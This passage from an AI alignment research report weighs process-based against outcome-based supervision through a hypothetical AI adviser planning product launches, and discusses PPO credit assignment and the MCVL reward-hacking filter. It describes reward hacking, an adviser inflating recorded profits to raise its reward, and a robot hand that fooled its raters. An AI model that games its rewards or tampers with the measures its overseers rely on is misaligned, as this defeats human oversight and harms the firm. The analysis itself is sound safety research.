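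The real outcome seems to matter in the policy's reward as well as in the scorer's training. *PRPO* (2026) discusses models that collapse when developers train them on step scores alone, and attributes the collapse to fluctuations in the scores, which can push the model in conflicting directions. If training subtracts the average score from each step, a correct but difficult step can count against the model because the easier steps around it scored higher. *PRPO* concludes that even perfectly estimated step scores are unsafe on their own when training uses them this way, so it ties them to the outcome reward.

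Even when the reward includes the real outcome, that outcome may have little effect on the credit given to early steps. PPO, the training algorithm in both the 2022 and the 2025 over-optimisation experiments, commonly mixes real rewards with a learned value estimate, in proportions set by a parameter λ between 0 and 1. Without discounting, a final reward has a weight of λᵏ in the credit for a step taken k steps earlier, and value estimates make up the rest.

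| Steps before the end | Weight of the final result if λ is 0.95 | Weight if λ is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 1 |

When λ is 0.95, the final answer in a 1,000-token solution has almost no direct effect on the credit for the opening tokens. If the value estimate is biased, training will reinforce the wrong openings until the estimate improves. Setting λ to 1 removes this bias by using the full return, but it adds noise because every later mistake lowers the credit for a good opening.

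VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al., 2024) avoids the learned estimate by scoring each step by the results of new attempts that continue from it, as Math-Shepherd does. Cui and colleagues say that such methods need about ten times as many rollouts. That is feasible for mathematics problems but impossible for two-year launches.

All these methods depend on fast results. PRIME's scorer learns from the current policy's own answers, whereas the manufacturer's evidence is 24 versions old. Wolf and colleagues also got labels on the latest policy immediately, because a model supplied them. These results don't show that correction works over years. Researchers could easily study the delay by withholding each batch's answers from the scorer until 24 updates later. This would at least show whether correction fails gradually as the evidence gets older or stops working at some point.

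### Tampering with the late result

So far this report has treated the profit in the accounts as the true outcome, but the adviser has two years to influence it. The generous reporting system and the surplus shipment both change the profit figure, which is supposed to be used to find the proxy's mistakes.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge this kind of gap in their experiments. Their curves show the difference between a proxy and the gold model's labels, but not any difference between those labels and what people really want. They mention a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. More labels from the same viewers wouldn't have corrected this, because the viewers believed the hand was holding the ball.

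A late verdict can have the same weakness. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, hindsight worked because the evaluator learned whether the product met the shopper's requirement. In month 24, the manufacturer's board may instead judge a launch by reading a report the adviser wrote. If the board wrongly concludes from the report that bad luck caused the losses, the developers will revise a sound forecast of failure in the wrong direction.

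The adviser's incentive to tamper depends on how the developers use the result. If they credit the month-24 profit to every step, the adviser gains directly from inflating it. If they reward each recommendation only with an early forecast and never refit the forecaster, inflating the accounts does not increase the adviser's reward. Refitting the forecaster on those accounts restores the incentive for later versions of the adviser, because the forecaster can learn that generous reporting predicts high profits.

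The firm can make tampering less attractive by measuring something the adviser finds harder to influence, such as cash received after shops have returned their unsold stock. It can also audit some launches at random. If a trick adds $1 million to the recorded profit and auditors check one launch in ten, then each time they catch it they must remove the false profit and subtract more than $9 million from the adviser's reward. Otherwise the trick still raises the adviser's reward on average. This calculation assumes that the auditors always recognise the trick, so the firm again depends on somebody's judgement.

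### A supervisor who learns from results

The reply to the collapse argument also overlooks that process-based supervision can benefit from correction. A launch supervisor can read the accounts, and if the plans she liked keep failing, she will presumably start to rate such plans lower.

Suppose she predicts the profit for each kind of plan by averaging her initial opinion with the results so far, and gives her opinion as much weight as 20 launches. After ten finished launches of one kind, the results make up a third of her prediction, and after 120 they make up 86%. By then her scores are nearly a statistical index, even though she still writes each one down before the launch.

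Her approval is still independent of the current launch in the sense that MONA requires. The adviser's recommendation in month 1 affects that launch's profit, which in turn affects how she rates other launches two years later. But training doesn't use those later ratings to score the original recommendation, so the adviser gains nothing from trying to educate or mislead her.

But the distinction becomes less reassuring over several generations of launches. Suppose early versions of the adviser sometimes recommend the generous reporting system by chance. Two years later, the supervisor notices that these launches recorded unusually high profits. If she doesn't know why, she will start to approve of the system in month 1, and training will reinforce it one step at a time. The hack then spreads through what she learns from past launches, probably more slowly than it would in ordinary reinforcement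 learning, which passes rewards back from later months.

The lesson she draws from a result therefore matters more than whether she draws one. If she investigates the high profits and finds warehouses full of unwanted goods, the same results will lead her to rate the system lower. A predictor fitted only to the profit figures can't detect those goods.

Heath's approval model had labelled examples of hacking to learn from. If the supervisor learned from recorded profits instead, a launch with inflated profits would be labelled a success rather than a hack.

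*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that models trained to grade reasoning steps often give high scores to steps that are plausible but wrong. One cause is that even a failed solution usually contains many correct steps before the decisive mistake, so the training data contain more good steps than bad. A failed launch might similarly have 22 sensible months and two terrible ones. A supervisor who reviewed it month by month would mostly see good decisions, and might grade more generously after studying the failure.

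Process-based supervision can therefore also improve with experience, after the same 24-month delay. Correction distinguishes the two approaches only when results can change the adviser even if no one can explain them. Outcome-based training can then lead the adviser to strategies that the supervisor would never have approved, including ones she would have been right to reject.

### Screening results before learning from them

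*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) proposes MCVL, a method that checks each surprising experience before it can be used in training. The check is meant to prevent successful hacks from correcting the system in the wrong direction.

MCVL first fits a reward model and a value estimate to experiences that contain no hacking. When it later receives a reward that differs noticeably from the reward model's prediction, it trains two temporary copies of the policy, one with the new experience and one without. It then runs both copies and scores them with the current reward model and value estimate, which it holds fixed during the comparison. If the copy trained with the new experience scores lower, MCVL discards the experience. Otherwise, it adds the experience to the training data, which can also be used to update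 the reward model and value estimate.

In one test, a program should push a box upwards, but a faulty cell at the bottom of the grid gives it 5 points each time it steps there. Under ordinary training, the program learns to keep returning to the cell, which moves the box down. Under MCVL, the copy trained on the 5 points also heads for the cell, but the fixed estimates give that behaviour a low score, so MCVL rejects the experience. In a variant where the bonus doesn't interfere with moving the box, MCVL accepts the same reward. Rejecting every surprising reward does worse, because some surprises are useful.

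Opryshko and colleagues tested seven small tasks, including one with a switch that corrupts the reward and others with simulated sensor faults. In all seven, MCVL performed about as well as a system trained on the true reward, while ordinary training usually learned the hack. Training with MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the robot-control tasks.

The paper also proves a limit on the damage. If the fixed estimates are always within ε of a policy's true value, MCVL will reject any experience that would make the policy worse by more than 2ε, and it will never reject one that would improve it by more than 2ε. Suppose a monthly reward model for the launch could be wrong by $10,000 each month, γ is 0.99 and the model of the market is perfect. Over 24 months, ε would be about $214,000, so a single accepted result could make the adviser up to $429,000 worse. The guarantee covers one decision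 at a time, so it doesn't rule out larger losses from several bad results in a row.

A comparison in the paper's appendix weakens the case for correction. The researchers removed the check and trained the policy on a reward model that they never updated after the initial, hack-free data. In five of the seven tasks, this did as well as training on the true reward. Freezing the model was necessary because, without a check, it would have learned to predict the hacking bonus and the policy would have pursued it. In these tasks, freezing the proxy was therefore safer than updating it on every reward. But in another task, where the reward model hadn't captured the true reward, the policy exploited its mistakes and performance collapsed.

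MCVL cannot prevent a hack that the estimates already rate highly. If the manufacturer's original records include profitable launches with generous reporting, the estimates will also rate further generous reporting highly. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the method as an addition to good reward design.

The same rule could also block the corrections that the manufacturer needs most. Suppose the fixed estimates overrate celebrity plans, and a celebrity launch fails. The copy that learns from the failure will avoid celebrities, so the estimates will give it a lower score, and MCVL would discard the evidence that they were wrong. The proof still holds, because estimates that confuse a 10% chance of success with a 90% chance have a very large ε. But the old judge's estimates determine which outcomes can correct them, so the protection against hacking brings back some of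 the dependence on the judge that real outcomes were supposed to remove.

A program that receives thousands of rewards an hour needs an automatic rule for this. The manufacturer receives only ten profit figures a month, so an accountant could investigate every surprising one before the developers decide whether to train on it.
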